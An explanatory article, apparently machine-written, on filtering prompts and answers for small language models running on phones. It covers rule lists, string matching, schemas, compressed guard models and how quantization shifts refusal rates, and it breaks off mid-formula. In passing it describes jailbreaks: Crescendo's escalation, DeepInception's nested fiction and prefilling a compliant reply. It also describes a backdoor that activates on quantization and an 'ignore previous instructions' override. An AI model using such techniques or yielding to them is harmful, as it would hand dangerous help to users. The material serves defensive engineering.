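# On-device content filtering for language models: policy rules, local monitoring and over-the-air safeguard updates

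## What is on-device content filtering, and why does a local model need it?

On-device content filtering means checking what a person asks a language model, and what the model answers, on the same phone, laptop or small board that runs the model. Hosted chatbots run in data centres, where the provider can add checks and change them at any time. A local model comes without those data-centre checks, so any check has to run on the same device, often with no network connection.

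The models concerned are small language models, which usually have a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) or fewer. In *Generative AI at the Edge*, Janapa Reddi puts models of under a billion parameters at roughly 100 megabytes to 2 gigabytes, and models of one to ten billion at 2 to 20 gigabytes. That is a lot for a phone, so developers usually shrink the model by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model of three billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, which allow only sixteen values per weight, it takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the scaling factors that turn those values back into ordinary numbers.

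A filter enforces a content policy, the list of what the system must not help with or say. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for Android phones built around a policy with five risk areas, twelve types of harm and 61 specific categories. The policy covers illegal activities, hate speech, misinformation and users who come to treat the chatbot as a human. Software cannot apply such a policy directly, but a developer can turn parts of it into policy rules, which are fixed patterns with an action attached ("if this phrase occurs, reject the request"). The alternative is a guard model, a separate model that reads a prompt or a response and labels it as allowed or forbidden. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two well-known families of guard models.

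### The path of one request

Suppose someone opens a chat app on a phone in flight mode and asks how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed. Before the language model starts, an input filter can compare the prompt with its rules or pass it to a guard model. If the filter rejects the request, the language model never runs, which also saves the energy of writing an answer. However, the filter has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would be harmful. If the same request appeared in a plot outline for a crime novel, the model might write a harmless paragraph or a working plan.

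If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A second check can run during this process, reading either the text so far or the model's internal numbers, and stop the answer partway through. Once the answer is complete, an output filter can read it before it reaches the screen. This last check has the best evidence because any harmful text is already there to read. It can also make the user wait the longest, since the app must either hold back the whole answer until the check finishes or show words as they arrive and risk withdrawing them.

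Some harm is visible only over several turns. Nakka and colleagues describe Crescendo, a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's refusals) that starts with innocent questions and escalates by referring back to the model's replies. Each message may not break any rule on its own, so a filter has to keep the conversation history to catch the attack.

The same checks can work well or badly depending on how developers arrange them. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) describe a system that makes four decisions around a small model: whether to admit a request, how to route it, whether the retrieved documents give enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the result. When they kept every check running but withheld the retrieved evidence from the release check, that check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The system assesses each request separately, so it has no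 conversation-level defence.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can fail in two ways, by letting harmful text through and by blocking harmless text. Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one score from 0 to 1, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.71 here.

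Precision and F1 depend heavily on the share of test prompts that are harmful. If the same filter is run on 10,000 prompts, again with 100 harmful ones, it still catches 80 of them but now flags 495 harmless prompts. Precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. Most people rarely ask a phone for anything dangerous, so a high F1 on a test set that is half harmful is a poor guide to how often the filter will wrongly flag a user's prompts. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better to real use, provided the test prompts resemble real ones.

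### Built in, bundled or downloaded

Who can install a filter, and who can remove it, depends on how the model came to be on the device.

Some models come with the operating system. Google ships Gemini Nano on Pixel phones from the Pixel 8 Pro onwards, and Microsoft put Phi Silica into Windows 11 on its Copilot+ PCs, where it rewrites and summarizes text in Word and Outlook. In these cases, one company chooses and compresses the model, can test the exact build it ships, and can place checks where apps and users cannot easily reach them.

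An app can also include its own model. Nakka and colleagues built a chat app this way with MLC-LLM, an engine for running language models on phones, and made their filter part of the app. The developer of such an app inherits most of the safety work. Zhou and colleagues describe a general trend in which local deployment moves responsibility from a model's central provider to whoever deploys it, which may be a small team with no moderation staff.

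In the remaining case, the user downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can fetch, run and alter, from a repository such as Hugging Face. There may be no filter unless the user wants one, and the user can also remove the model's refusals. The user could also unknowingly download a sabotaged copy. Nakka and colleagues built their threat model on a 2024 attack in which a model behaves well at full precision but turns malicious once somebody quantizes it. This risk is a good argument for a filter that does not depend on the model it guards.

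### What the server did, and what the device can afford

A provider that runs its own servers sees requests from all its users. If a new jailbreak appears in a thousand accounts in one morning, the provider can notice the pattern, suspend those accounts, and change one rule that applies to everyone's next request. With a fully local model, prompts never leave the device, which is much of its appeal but also prevents anyone from seeing such a pattern. There may be no account to suspend. The provider has to send a corrected rule to each device separately, and a phone that stays offline keeps the old one. *MOMAT* (2026), a paper on low-power defences, describes quantized models on such devices as typically running in isolation, without auxiliary safety models or server-side monitoring.

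A developer can't just move the server's checks onto the phone, either. WildGuard, a guard model that researchers often use to grade responses, has seven billion parameters. Even at 4 bits it would need about 3.5 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the three-billion-parameter model it would monitor. Every extra model also drains the battery and warms the device, and a phone that gets too warm slows its processor. Janapa Reddi points out that the limits are even tighter on wearables. A smartwatch may have only a few hundred megahertz of processing to spare for AI, and smart glasses are unpleasant to wear if they get hot.

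### Why the model's own refusals are not enough

Chat models learn during training to decline harmful requests, so a developer working with limited device memory might hope to do without a separate filter.

Some small models give unsafe responses to most harmful requests when no filter is running. Before turning on their filter, Nakka and colleagues tested seven quantized models on phones, ranging from 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters: Gemma, Gemma-2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5 mini, RedPajama, Llama-3.2 and InternLM-2.5. They used two sets of harmful requests, one of 50 and one of 120, all asked directly without any attempt to trick the models. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave "unsafe" responses to more than 80% of the requests.

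The score counts a response as "unsafe" if an automatic test, which looks for stock phrases, finds no refusal in it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, checked a similar keyword detector against human labels and found that it recognised only a third of the refusals in their sample. The sample deliberately included known failures, such as refusals typed with a curly apostrophe that the word list lacked, but outside those groups the detector still recognised only 60%. A response without a refusal can also be useless or harmless. The 80% may therefore well overstate real harm, but the problem remains, as the same study reproduces plain answers from Phi-2 and RedPajama on burglary, credit card fraud and phishing.

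Abbas and colleagues produced a better-calibrated figure by using human labels to correct automatic scores. They gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models of under two billion parameters. At 16 bits, before any compression, the models complied harmfully with an estimated 28% of the requests on average. The rate depends heavily on which model a developer picks. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, refused 99.8% of the requests by the automatic count.

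Refusal is fragile even in a model that refuses reliably, because it depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply, and anyone who controls the software can write those tokens. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports tests of this on the uncompressed Qwen2.5-3B. The model almost never complied with harmful requests when it opened its own reply. When Kaya supplied eight tokens of a compliant opening, an automatic judge that tended to undercount found harmful content in 18% of the replies.

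### What compression does to refusals

Compressing a model can change how its safeguards behave, so tests a developer runs at full precision may not hold for the compressed copy that ships. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this change "security drift" and stress that compression can weaken a safeguard, leave it unchanged or occasionally strengthen it.

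Skipping some of a model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, saves time. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in models that accept pictures as well as text, skipping layers only in the part that processes the picture and leaving the language model whole. The researchers paired harmful questions with harmless images and took the image data from an earlier layer than usual. Averaged over the layers where image processing could stop, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful responses to 64.6% of the researchers' own test prompts. Retraining the language model on image data from those earlier layers reduced this to 38.0%, and reduced the rate on another test set from 50.6% to 10.5%.

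On average, retraining produced a large improvement, but it fell well short of the consistent refusal reported in TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting*. Some of the exits are also unrealistic. With the earliest third, the model answered only about 25% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly, which is too low for a usable product. The latest third is a better guide, since accuracy was 74% and the harmful rate was still 48.5% before retraining. These results don't show what happens when a text-only model skips layers.

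Quantization is far more common, and the evidence on it is contradictory. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that every quantization method they tried weakened the safety of two older models with seven billion parameters. With random sampling turned up, quantizing Llama-2 with AWQ, a widely used method, raised the share of harmful instructions it followed from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits and to 39.1% at 8 bits. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, report that quantization consistently degraded safety in models with seven to eight billion parameters, and more so in Korean and Arabic than in English.

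*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports more alarming results. Of eleven 4-bit builds made with AWQ or a rival method, GPTQ, seven refused between 12 and 68 percentage points less often than the original models, while the quality of their ordinary text held steady or improved. Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. Phi-2 lost 55 under GPTQ, so Kadadekar's reference copy must have refused at least 55% of the harmful requests. In the phone tests above, Nakka and colleagues ran no full-precision comparison, so some of the compliance they saw may be due to compression. The two studies' prompts and judges differ too much to say how much.

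Other studies find little loss of safety on average. In the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 4-bit storage lowered refusals by 3.6 points and raised harmful compliance by 2.6, while 8-bit storage did no harm overall. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Prasad and Pal, who found standard 4-bit quantization close to neutral for safety in most models. That experiment found larger effects from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

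Differences between models explain only part of this disagreement. Llama-3.2-1B lost over 60 points in Kadadekar's tests but 0.4 in those of Abbas and colleagues, who used a different 4-bit format called NF4. In Kadadekar's data, the six builds in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, changed by less than 3 points. The rounding method evidently matters, and perhaps the particular software does too. Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often, while Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no significant change, though Kaya used jailbreak prompts.

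Kaya's experiment comes closest to an explanation. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, against 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, continued into harmful content more often than the original once its reply had opened compliantly, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift. Kaya then replaced the rounding error (the difference between the 4-bit and original weights) with random errors of the same size, and on average the effect almost disappeared. Scaling the real error up or down changed the effect roughly in proportion. Reversing its sign reversed the estimated direction of the effect, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. The change therefore seems to come from the specific pattern of rounding in each build. Half of the real error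 cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but barely affected how well it predicted ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the change.

Developers compress the weights and also the cache, which stores what a running model has computed for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates for different cache precisions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.1% of harmful requests with an uncompressed cache, 94.4% at 4 bits and 40.6% at 2 bits. The requests a model refuses can change even when its overall refusal rate barely does. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points at 4 bits, but the model answered 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused.

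Kaya recommends comparing every quantized build with its original and using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build in that study shifted significantly. The weights of a three-billion-parameter model take up about 3 gigabytes at 8 bits, compared with 1.5 at 4 bits, and the device also needs room for the filter.

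## How do precompiled policy rules work?

The smallest filter a device can run is a list of policy rules. A thousand phrases of twenty characters each take up about 20 kilobytes, and a phone can check a prompt against all of them in well under a millisecond. The check is fast because software compiles the list before any prompt arrives into a structure that lets the phone look for every phrase while scanning the prompt only once.

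### From a policy to a pattern

Suppose a chat app's content policy forbids help with burglary. A program can't search a prompt for that idea, so the developer has to guess which words people will use. The developer might write the rule "if the prompt contains 'pick a lock', reject it".

| Prompt | Harmful? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do I pick a lock on my neighbour's door? | Yes | Rejected |
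| How can I get through my neighbour's door without a key? | Yes | Let through |
| Help me pick a lock for my new bike. | No | Rejected |

The rule blocks the direct request but misses the paraphrase, and it also blocks a shopper's request. A second rule for "without a key" would catch the paraphrase but also block requests from people locked out of their own homes.

Variations in spelling and typing can also prevent a match. "Pick  a LOCK", with capitals and a double space, doesn't match the rule letter for letter. Filters therefore normalise the text first, converting it to lower case, reducing runs of spaces to one, removing invisible characters and using a single kind of apostrophe. The phrases on the list must be normalised in the same way. Abbas and colleagues' refusal detector didn't normalise apostrophes, so it missed refusals typed with a curly one.

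Normalising too much creates false matches. A filter that deletes every space to catch "s c a m" will also find "scam" in "tennis camp". The filter should also keep the original text, because it must remove or replace text there, not in the normalised copy.

### Reading the text once

*Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a method that finds every phrase on a list in a single pass through the text. Trying each phrase separately at every position takes work that grows with the number of phrases multiplied by the length of the text. Aho and Corasick wrote their method for a library search program at Bell Laboratories, but it suits a list of forbidden phrases equally well.

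"Efficient String Matching" (Aho and Corasick, 1975) uses the words *he*, *she*, *his* and *hers* as an example. The compiler arranges them in a tree of states, each representing the letters matched so far. *He* needs the states "h" and "he", and *she* adds "s", "sh" and "she". *His* shares its first letter with *he*, so it adds only "hi" and "his". *Hers* continues from "he" with "her" and "hers". With the empty starting state, the tree has ten states.

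The compiler then gives each state a fallback link for when the next letter doesn't fit. The link leads to the longest ending of the current letters that also begins a word on the list. From "she" it leads to "he", and from "his" it leads to "s", because *she* begins with an s. If no ending qualifies, the link leads back to the start. The compiler also records both *she* and *he* as matches at the state "she", because *she* ends in *he*.

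Here is what happens when the finished machine reads "ushers":

| Letter | State after reading it | Words reported |
|---|---|---|
| u | start | |
| s | s | |
| h | sh | |
| e | she | *she*, *he* |
| r | her | |
| s | hers | *hers* |

When the machine reaches the letter r, it has matched "she", but no word on the list begins with "sher". It therefore follows the link from "she" to "he" and continues to "her". It finds three overlapping words without going back in the text.

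Scanning a text of *n* characters takes fewer than 2*n* moves, however many phrases are on the list. Every character causes exactly one ordinary move, which lengthens the current state by at most one letter. Every fallback shortens it by at least one, so there are always fewer fallbacks than ordinary moves. "Ushers", for example, takes seven moves. Reporting the matches takes additional time in proportion to their number, so the total time is proportional to *n* + *m* for *m* matches. A filter that only has to reject a prompt can stop at the first match.

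A 2,000-character prompt needs at most 4,000 moves. At 100 million moves per second, a cautious estimate for a phone, that would take 0.04 milliseconds. Compiling the list takes time proportional to the combined length of its phrases, but the device only has to do it when the list changes.

Aho and Corasick compared their new search program with the old one on about ten million characters of library citations. Processor time fell from 47 minutes to 11 with 15 keywords, and from 76 minutes to 13 with 24 keywords. The new program spent most of its time reading and unpacking the text.

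A mild form of over-blocking occurs when a keyword matches part of a longer word. A librarian who searches for "ion" probably wants "ions" but not "motion". One library search program let the user choose whether extra letters could come before the keyword, after it, on both sides or not at all. Content rules need the same setting, or "pick a lock" will also match "pick a locker".

Memory depends on how the developer stores the machine. A complete table lists the next state for every state and every possible character, so the machine needs no fallbacks. A thousand phrases of twenty characters need up to 20,000 states. With 256 possible byte values and 4 bytes per entry, the table would take up about 20 megabytes. Storing only the moves that exist should reduce this to a few hundred kilobytes. Aho and Corasick used direct tables for the most frequently used states and short lists for the others.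 They expected removing the fallbacks to add little speed, because the machine usually spends most of its time in the starting state, which has no fallback.

### Patterns instead of fixed phrases

A regular expression is a compact way to write a set of strings. For example, `pick(ing)? (a|the|this) lock` covers six phrases, from "pick a lock" to "picking this lock". A compiler can turn this pattern into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads text. The Aho–Corasick machine is a simple finite automaton.

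General patterns can take much more time or memory to match than plain phrases. Aho and Corasick describe two ways to match a pattern of length *r* against a text of length *n*. The program can follow every possible partial match at once, which takes time proportional to *r* times *n*. It can also work out all the combinations in advance and then read the text with one move per character, but the resulting machine may need around 2<sup>*r*</sup> states, or about a million for a pattern of length 20. Most patterns need far fewer, but a developer who accepts arbitrary patterns needs a limit.

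Phones already run precompiled patterns on a large scale to block advertisements. Safari accepts up to 150,000 blocking rules for web addresses. Apple's *ContentExtensionCompiler.cpp*, part of the source code for this feature, turns patterns into automata and then into bytecode, which is a compact set of instructions that the browser can run. The code limits the size of the intermediate automata to 75,000. This example shows that phones have enough computing power for the matching, but not that it would catch much harmful text, because conversation is far less regular than web addresses.

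### Actions, scope and precedence

In the rule format published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, each rule for the on-device model has a regular expression, an action to take when the expression matches, and optional replacement text. The action can reject the whole output, always redact the matching words, or redact them only if they don't also occur in the input. The third option is useful when a person asks for a summary of an angry email, because the summary can repeat a swear word from the email while the filter redacts any that the model adds.

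Editing an answer is less disruptive than rejecting it, but the order in which edit and reject rules run matters. Suppose one rule removes "damn" from answers and another rejects any answer that contains "pick a lock". If the reject rule runs first, "pick a damn lock" gets past it, and the edit then produces the forbidden phrase. The filter should run the reject rules again after editing.

If the app shows words as the model writes them, the filter might recognise a phrase only after the user has read half of it. The Aho–Corasick machine can prevent this for fixed phrases. Its current state always represents the longest ending of the text that could still grow into a phrase on the list, so the app can hold back only those characters and show everything before them. With the four words above, it would hold back "sh" until the next letter arrived. However, if a rule rejects the entire answer,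 the app still has to withdraw whatever it has already shown.

A rule's scope determines where it applies. Some rules belong only on the input, such as one that looks for attempts to override the developer's instructions, while others belong on the output. Scope also depends on language. An English rule against "die" would match one of the most common words in German, where it means "the". Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists content filtering and evaluation by locale (language and region) among its safeguards. Rules can also differ between features of the same product. A rule that blocks mentions of crime might suit a tool for writing birthday cards but not one that summarises news. In *model execution.proto*, Chromium's developers expect each feature that uses the on-device model to have one configuration of its own.

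When two rules conflict, the filter needs an order of precedence. Zhou and colleagues use a fixed order. Their system immediately admits any prompt that matches a pattern on a list of harmless requests. Of the remaining prompts, it rejects those that match a blocking rule or are flagged by Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for jailbreaks and similar manipulation, and admits the rest.

A harmless pattern such as "for my new bike" would prevent the false alarm for the shopper in the example above. It would also let through "How do I pick a lock on my neighbour's shed? It's for my new bike", and the classifier could no longer stop that request. Zhou and colleagues' system still checks the answer before release, but an app without an output filter would have no further check. It is safer to let each harmless pattern cancel only the blocking rule that causes the false alarm, so that the other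 checks stay on.

In other systems, precedence depends on a rule's position in the file. In an ad-blocking example on Searchfox, a website for reading source code, an exception cancels only the rules before it. Developers therefore have to add it after all the other network rules, according to a comment in the code.

### Apple's rule files

In mid-2025 an outside developer published a set of rule files that Apple uses with its generative models. Each feature has its own files, which group rules by what happens after a match. A reject list contains phrases that block the text, a remove list contains phrases to delete, and a replace list pairs phrases with substitutes. A separate list contains regular expressions that cause a rejection.

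Chromium's format attaches an action to each rule, while Apple's files group the rules by action. Both can have the same effect on a given text, but Apple's layout makes it easy to see everything that would block a request. It also separates plain phrases from regular expressions, so software could use the Aho–Corasick method for the phrases and reserve compilation, which takes more computation, for the patterns.

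Readers on the forum Hacker News noticed that one file combined rules for avoiding talk of death with rules for capitalising Apple's brand names correctly. Replacement rules can correct a trademark or soften an insult, and Apple uses them for both safety and house style. The number of rules in a file is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it gives.

Another reader noticed that the file did not seem to include "unalive", a euphemism for killing or suicide. Others in the discussion explained that people had adopted the word because video platforms penalised the ordinary terms. Apple's software might still catch the word, because Apple also uses trained guardrails, which a later section describes. But the gap shows how quickly a list can fall behind, particularly when people choose new words to avoid it.

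### Limiting the output to a fixed form

The rules so far list what the model must not write. A developer can instead list what it may write and make everything else impossible. This works well when an app needs a category, a number or a choice from a menu rather than free conversation.

Apple's *Generating Swift data structures with guided generation* describes how developers can restrict the form of answers from the model built into Apple's devices. The developer supplies a schema that defines the permitted form. In the examples, a restaurant's soup of the day must be tomato, chicken noodle or clam chowder, and a cat's age must be a whole number from 0 to 20.

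The software enforces the schema each time it picks the next token. Normally, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. With a schema, the software first sets the probability of every token that would break the required form to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. Suppose the model gives the first tokens of the three soups probabilities of 3%, 1% and 1%, and gives the other 95% to insults. The soups then end up with 60%, 20% and 20%, and the insults with zero. A jailbreak can change which soup appears in that field, but it can't put burglary instructions there.

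Similarly, *on device model execution config.proto* in Google's Chromium browser lets a developer restrict a response with a schema or a regular expression. A regular expression can therefore define the only text the model may produce, as well as text it must not produce.

A schema offers little protection in fields that accept free text. Apple's cat example also asks for a name and a one-sentence description of the cat's personality, and the model could put an insult in either without breaking the schema. Even a strict schema doesn't make an answer true or safe. If an app asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix and permits only "yes" or "no", a wrong "yes" fits the schema and could hurt someone.

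A schema also doesn't prevent false alarms from other filters. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a post on the Apple Developer Forums, describes a developer's report that Apple's guardrails blocked a harmless sporting name during schema-limited generation on iOS 27. The developer asks whether the model should produce only the type of display and a verified number, such as an instruction to show the card for player 12. The app would then look up the name itself. This is a good way to use a small model, since it can't get the name wrong if it never has to write it.

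The same idea applies to inputs. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, recommends offering people a list of built-in prompts when an app doesn't need free text. The developer then controls every prompt and can test each one before release. However, people lose the flexibility to write their own prompts, which a general chatbot needs.

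### Where rules work and where they fail

Rules add almost no delay. Zhou and colleagues' decision log shows 0 milliseconds for a prompt that one of their rules rejected, and 917 milliseconds for a harmless question that went through the whole system. On 400 harmful prompts, their complete system averaged 297 milliseconds per request because it rejected most of them before the model ran. Without the input check, the average was 4,008 milliseconds. That check also included the classifier, so the rules account for only part of the time saved.

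Rules are also predictable. The same text always gives the same result, and a developer can run a new rule over a million harmless sentences to see which ones it would block. When a user complains, the developer can find the rule responsible in the log. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the prompt tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and then asks how to make a bomb. The log shows that the rule against overriding instructions was triggered, so the developer knows that this test doesn't show whether a rule against bomb-making works.

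Rules are also easy to change. Zhou and colleagues keep theirs in a configuration file, which a developer can edit without retraining the model. A correction may be only a few kilobytes, but it still has to reach the phone. A later section covers delivery.

These advantages don't help with the paraphrase in the burglary example. If a request has five parts and people can express each in four ways, there are 1,024 versions of it in one language. Regular expressions can cover many of them at once, but broader patterns also match more harmless sentences. In its talk, Apple suggests a deny list of keywords for an app such as a trivia game that should avoid certain subjects, and recommends a trained classifier to developers who want something more robust.

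Nakka and colleagues first tried keyword rules when designing their filter for Android phones, but found that the rules did not account for meaning and failed to generalise across different kinds of questions. They dropped the rules and trained a classifier to assess the whole prompt.

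## How can a safety classifier be made small enough for a phone?

A trained classifier can learn that "How can I get through my neighbour's door without a key?" may be a burglary question, but it needs far more memory than a list of phrases. Developers have three main ways to make one fit on a phone. They can train a small text classifier that returns a single verdict. They can compress a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" and names a category of harm. Or they can add a few million weights to the chat model already on the phone so that it can also classify text as safe or unsafe.

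### A small classifier with one verdict

Nakka and colleagues built the classifier for their Android filter, LiteLMGuard, from a general-purpose text model called ELECTRA. ELECTRA has 15 million parameters and takes up about 60 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. It is an encoder, so it reads the whole prompt at once and turns it into numbers instead of writing a reply. A final layer converts those numbers into a verdict, which the app uses to pass the prompt on or reject it.

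The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the training data. For each of the 61 categories in their policy, they asked it for 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not, for a total of 2,440. They trained seven kinds of classifier on this data. ELECTRA did best, with 97.75% accuracy on prompts held back for testing. The published error rates correspond to 11 mistakes in 488 prompts.

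On three phones (a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21), the filter took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on average. Few people would notice that delay when the answer itself takes seconds to write, but individual prompts took up to 480 milliseconds on the Pixel.

The researchers also ran the filter on the sets of 50 and 120 harmful requests they had used to test the chat models. They submitted each request directly and through two jailbreaks, and the filter classified about 94% of the prompts correctly. It caught every prompt that used DeepInception, a jailbreak that places the request inside nested fictional scenes.

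### Why 97.75% says so little

The same chatbot wrote both the training prompts and the test prompts behind the 97.75% score, following the same two instructions, so a classifier can score well by learning the chatbot's habits of phrasing. AvgWordVec, one of the seven models, reached 94.67% even though it averages the numbers that represent each word and ignores word order. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to tell the two halves of this data set apart in most cases. It helps much less with real users, as the shopper who wanted to pick a lock for a bike shows.

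The 94% figure is better evidence because other people compiled those requests. However, both sets contain only harmful requests, so "accuracy" is just recall, and a filter that rejected everything would score 100%. Neither figure measures how often LiteLMGuard would block an ordinary user's requests.

Nakka and colleagues checked whether the new requests resembled their training prompts. The average similarity in meaning was only 0.12 to 0.13, where 1 means identical. The average is a weak check, though, because one close match among the training prompts is enough to make a test prompt easy, and the closest pair scored 0.976.

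A classifier of nearly the same size did much worse on a different test. SupraLabs' *SupraSafety-18M*, a model card from June 2026, describes an 18-million-parameter encoder trained on 42,171 English prompts, 17 times as many as in Nakka and colleagues' whole data set. The encoder's accuracy on 590 validation prompts was 81.2%. A harder test probably explains much of the gap, but part of it may exist because SupraLabs trained its model from scratch, while ELECTRA had already been trained on general text.

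SupraLabs also reports an F1 of 0.859, but the published precision and recall imply that about two-thirds of the validation prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 0.81. They also imply that the model wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

The same model can also do very well on one test and badly on another. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) trained a 322-million-parameter encoder to tell harmful prompts from legitimate legal and compliance questions in Chinese. It scored 98.85% on 607 unseen prompts from Chen's own collection, but 56.81% on a broader Chinese safety benchmark, down from 60.33% before the specialised training. Mixing general examples into the training raised the benchmark score to about 65%. Chen ran the model on a data-centre chip, but the problem would be the same on a phone.

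### Compressing a guard that writes its verdict

Meta's Llama Guard models output the word "safe" for a harmless conversation and "unsafe", followed by a category code such as S2, for a harmful one. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes how Meta shrank such a guard to about a seventh of its size. Newer small guards exist, but few papers document the compression as fully.

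| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B at 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| After removing layers and narrowing the rest | 2.1 GB |
| After storing most weights in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| After storing the input vocabulary in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| After cutting the output vocabulary to 20 tokens | 0.44 GB |

The starting model has about 1.2 billion parameters. It uses one large table both to read tokens and to choose the next one, but Meta's phone software had to store a separate copy for each use, so the model had 1.5 billion parameters on a phone.

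**Removing layers.** Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each of which makes changes to a running list of numbers for every token. The researchers compared the list before and after each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction:

similarity = (*x*<sub>in</sub> · *x*<sub>out</sub>) / (|*x*<sub>in</sub>| |*x*<sub>out</sub>|)

A layer with a similarity close to 1 changes very little, so the model can do without it. The paper states this rule backwards, evidently by mistake. The researchers kept 12 layers. Each layer also contains a block that expands 2,048 numbers to 8,192 and then reduces them again. The researchers measured the average squared value of each of the 8,192 units and narrowed the block to 6,400 units. After both cuts, the model had 1,123 million parameters.

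**Rounding the weights.** The next step divides the weights into groups of 256 and gives each group a scaling factor *s*. The software divides every weight *w* by *s*, rounds the result to a whole number and limits it to the range from −8 to 7:

*s* = max|*w*| / 7.5

*q* = clip(round(*w*/*s*), −8, 7)

To use a weight, the software multiplies *q* by *s* again. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.30, so that *s* is 0.04:

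| Original weight | Divided by *s* | Stored value *q* | Weight after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.28 |
| 0.13 | 3.25 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −5.25 | −5 | −0.20 |

The first weight would round to 8, but 7 is the highest value available. One unusually large weight also makes the steps coarser for the other 255 in its group.

In most of the quantization experiments described earlier, researchers rounded a model's weights after training. Fedorov and colleagues included the rounding in training so that the model could adapt to it. However, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which provides no information about which way to adjust the weight. The researchers therefore calculated the adjustments as if the rounded value changed steadily with the weight.

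The input vocabulary table, which stores 2,048 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens, made up 23% of the pruned model. Rounding these numbers to 4 bits without any special training barely affected accuracy.

A chat model needs a large vocabulary to write with, but this guard uses only 20 tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, the letter S, a comma, a line break and an end marker. The researchers deleted the rest of the output table, which reduced it from 262.6 million parameters to 40,960 and saved 131 megabytes. About 860 million weights remain, which take up 430 megabytes at half a byte each, not counting the scaling factors.

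To recover accuracy, the researchers trained the small model to imitate a guard with eight billion parameters, which supplies probabilities rather than just labels. If the larger guard rates one prompt 60% likely to be unsafe and another 99%, the small model can learn that the first is borderline. This method raised F1 by 0.013 compared with ordinary training.

On Meta's internal English test, the compressed guard had an F1 of 0.904 and a false positive rate of 8.4%, compared with 0.899 and 9.0% for the uncompressed 1B guard. Compression therefore did no visible harm in English, but results in other languages were mixed. The 8B guard was clearly better, with an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4.0%.

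Fedorov and colleagues ran the compressed guard on the ordinary processor of a Motorola Razr, without an AI accelerator. It generated at least 30 tokens per second and produced its first token within 2.5 seconds. Most of the delay comes before the first token, while the phone processes the conversation. Once the guard has generated "unsafe", the rest of the verdict takes about four tokens, or 0.13 seconds. An app that checks both the prompt and the answer has to wait for this processing twice. Adding the guard to a 4-bit chat model with three billion parameters also increases the memory needed by nearly 30%.

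### Using the chat model as its own guard

A phone with a separate guard has to store two language models, the guard and the chat model. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Samsung, avoids this duplication by turning the chat model into a guard with an adapter, a small set of added weights. The researchers trained only the adapter and a new output layer, and left the original weights unchanged.

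The adapter uses a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a table of weights *W*, it learns two narrow tables, *A* and *B*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The guard then uses

*W* + (*α*/*r*)*AB*

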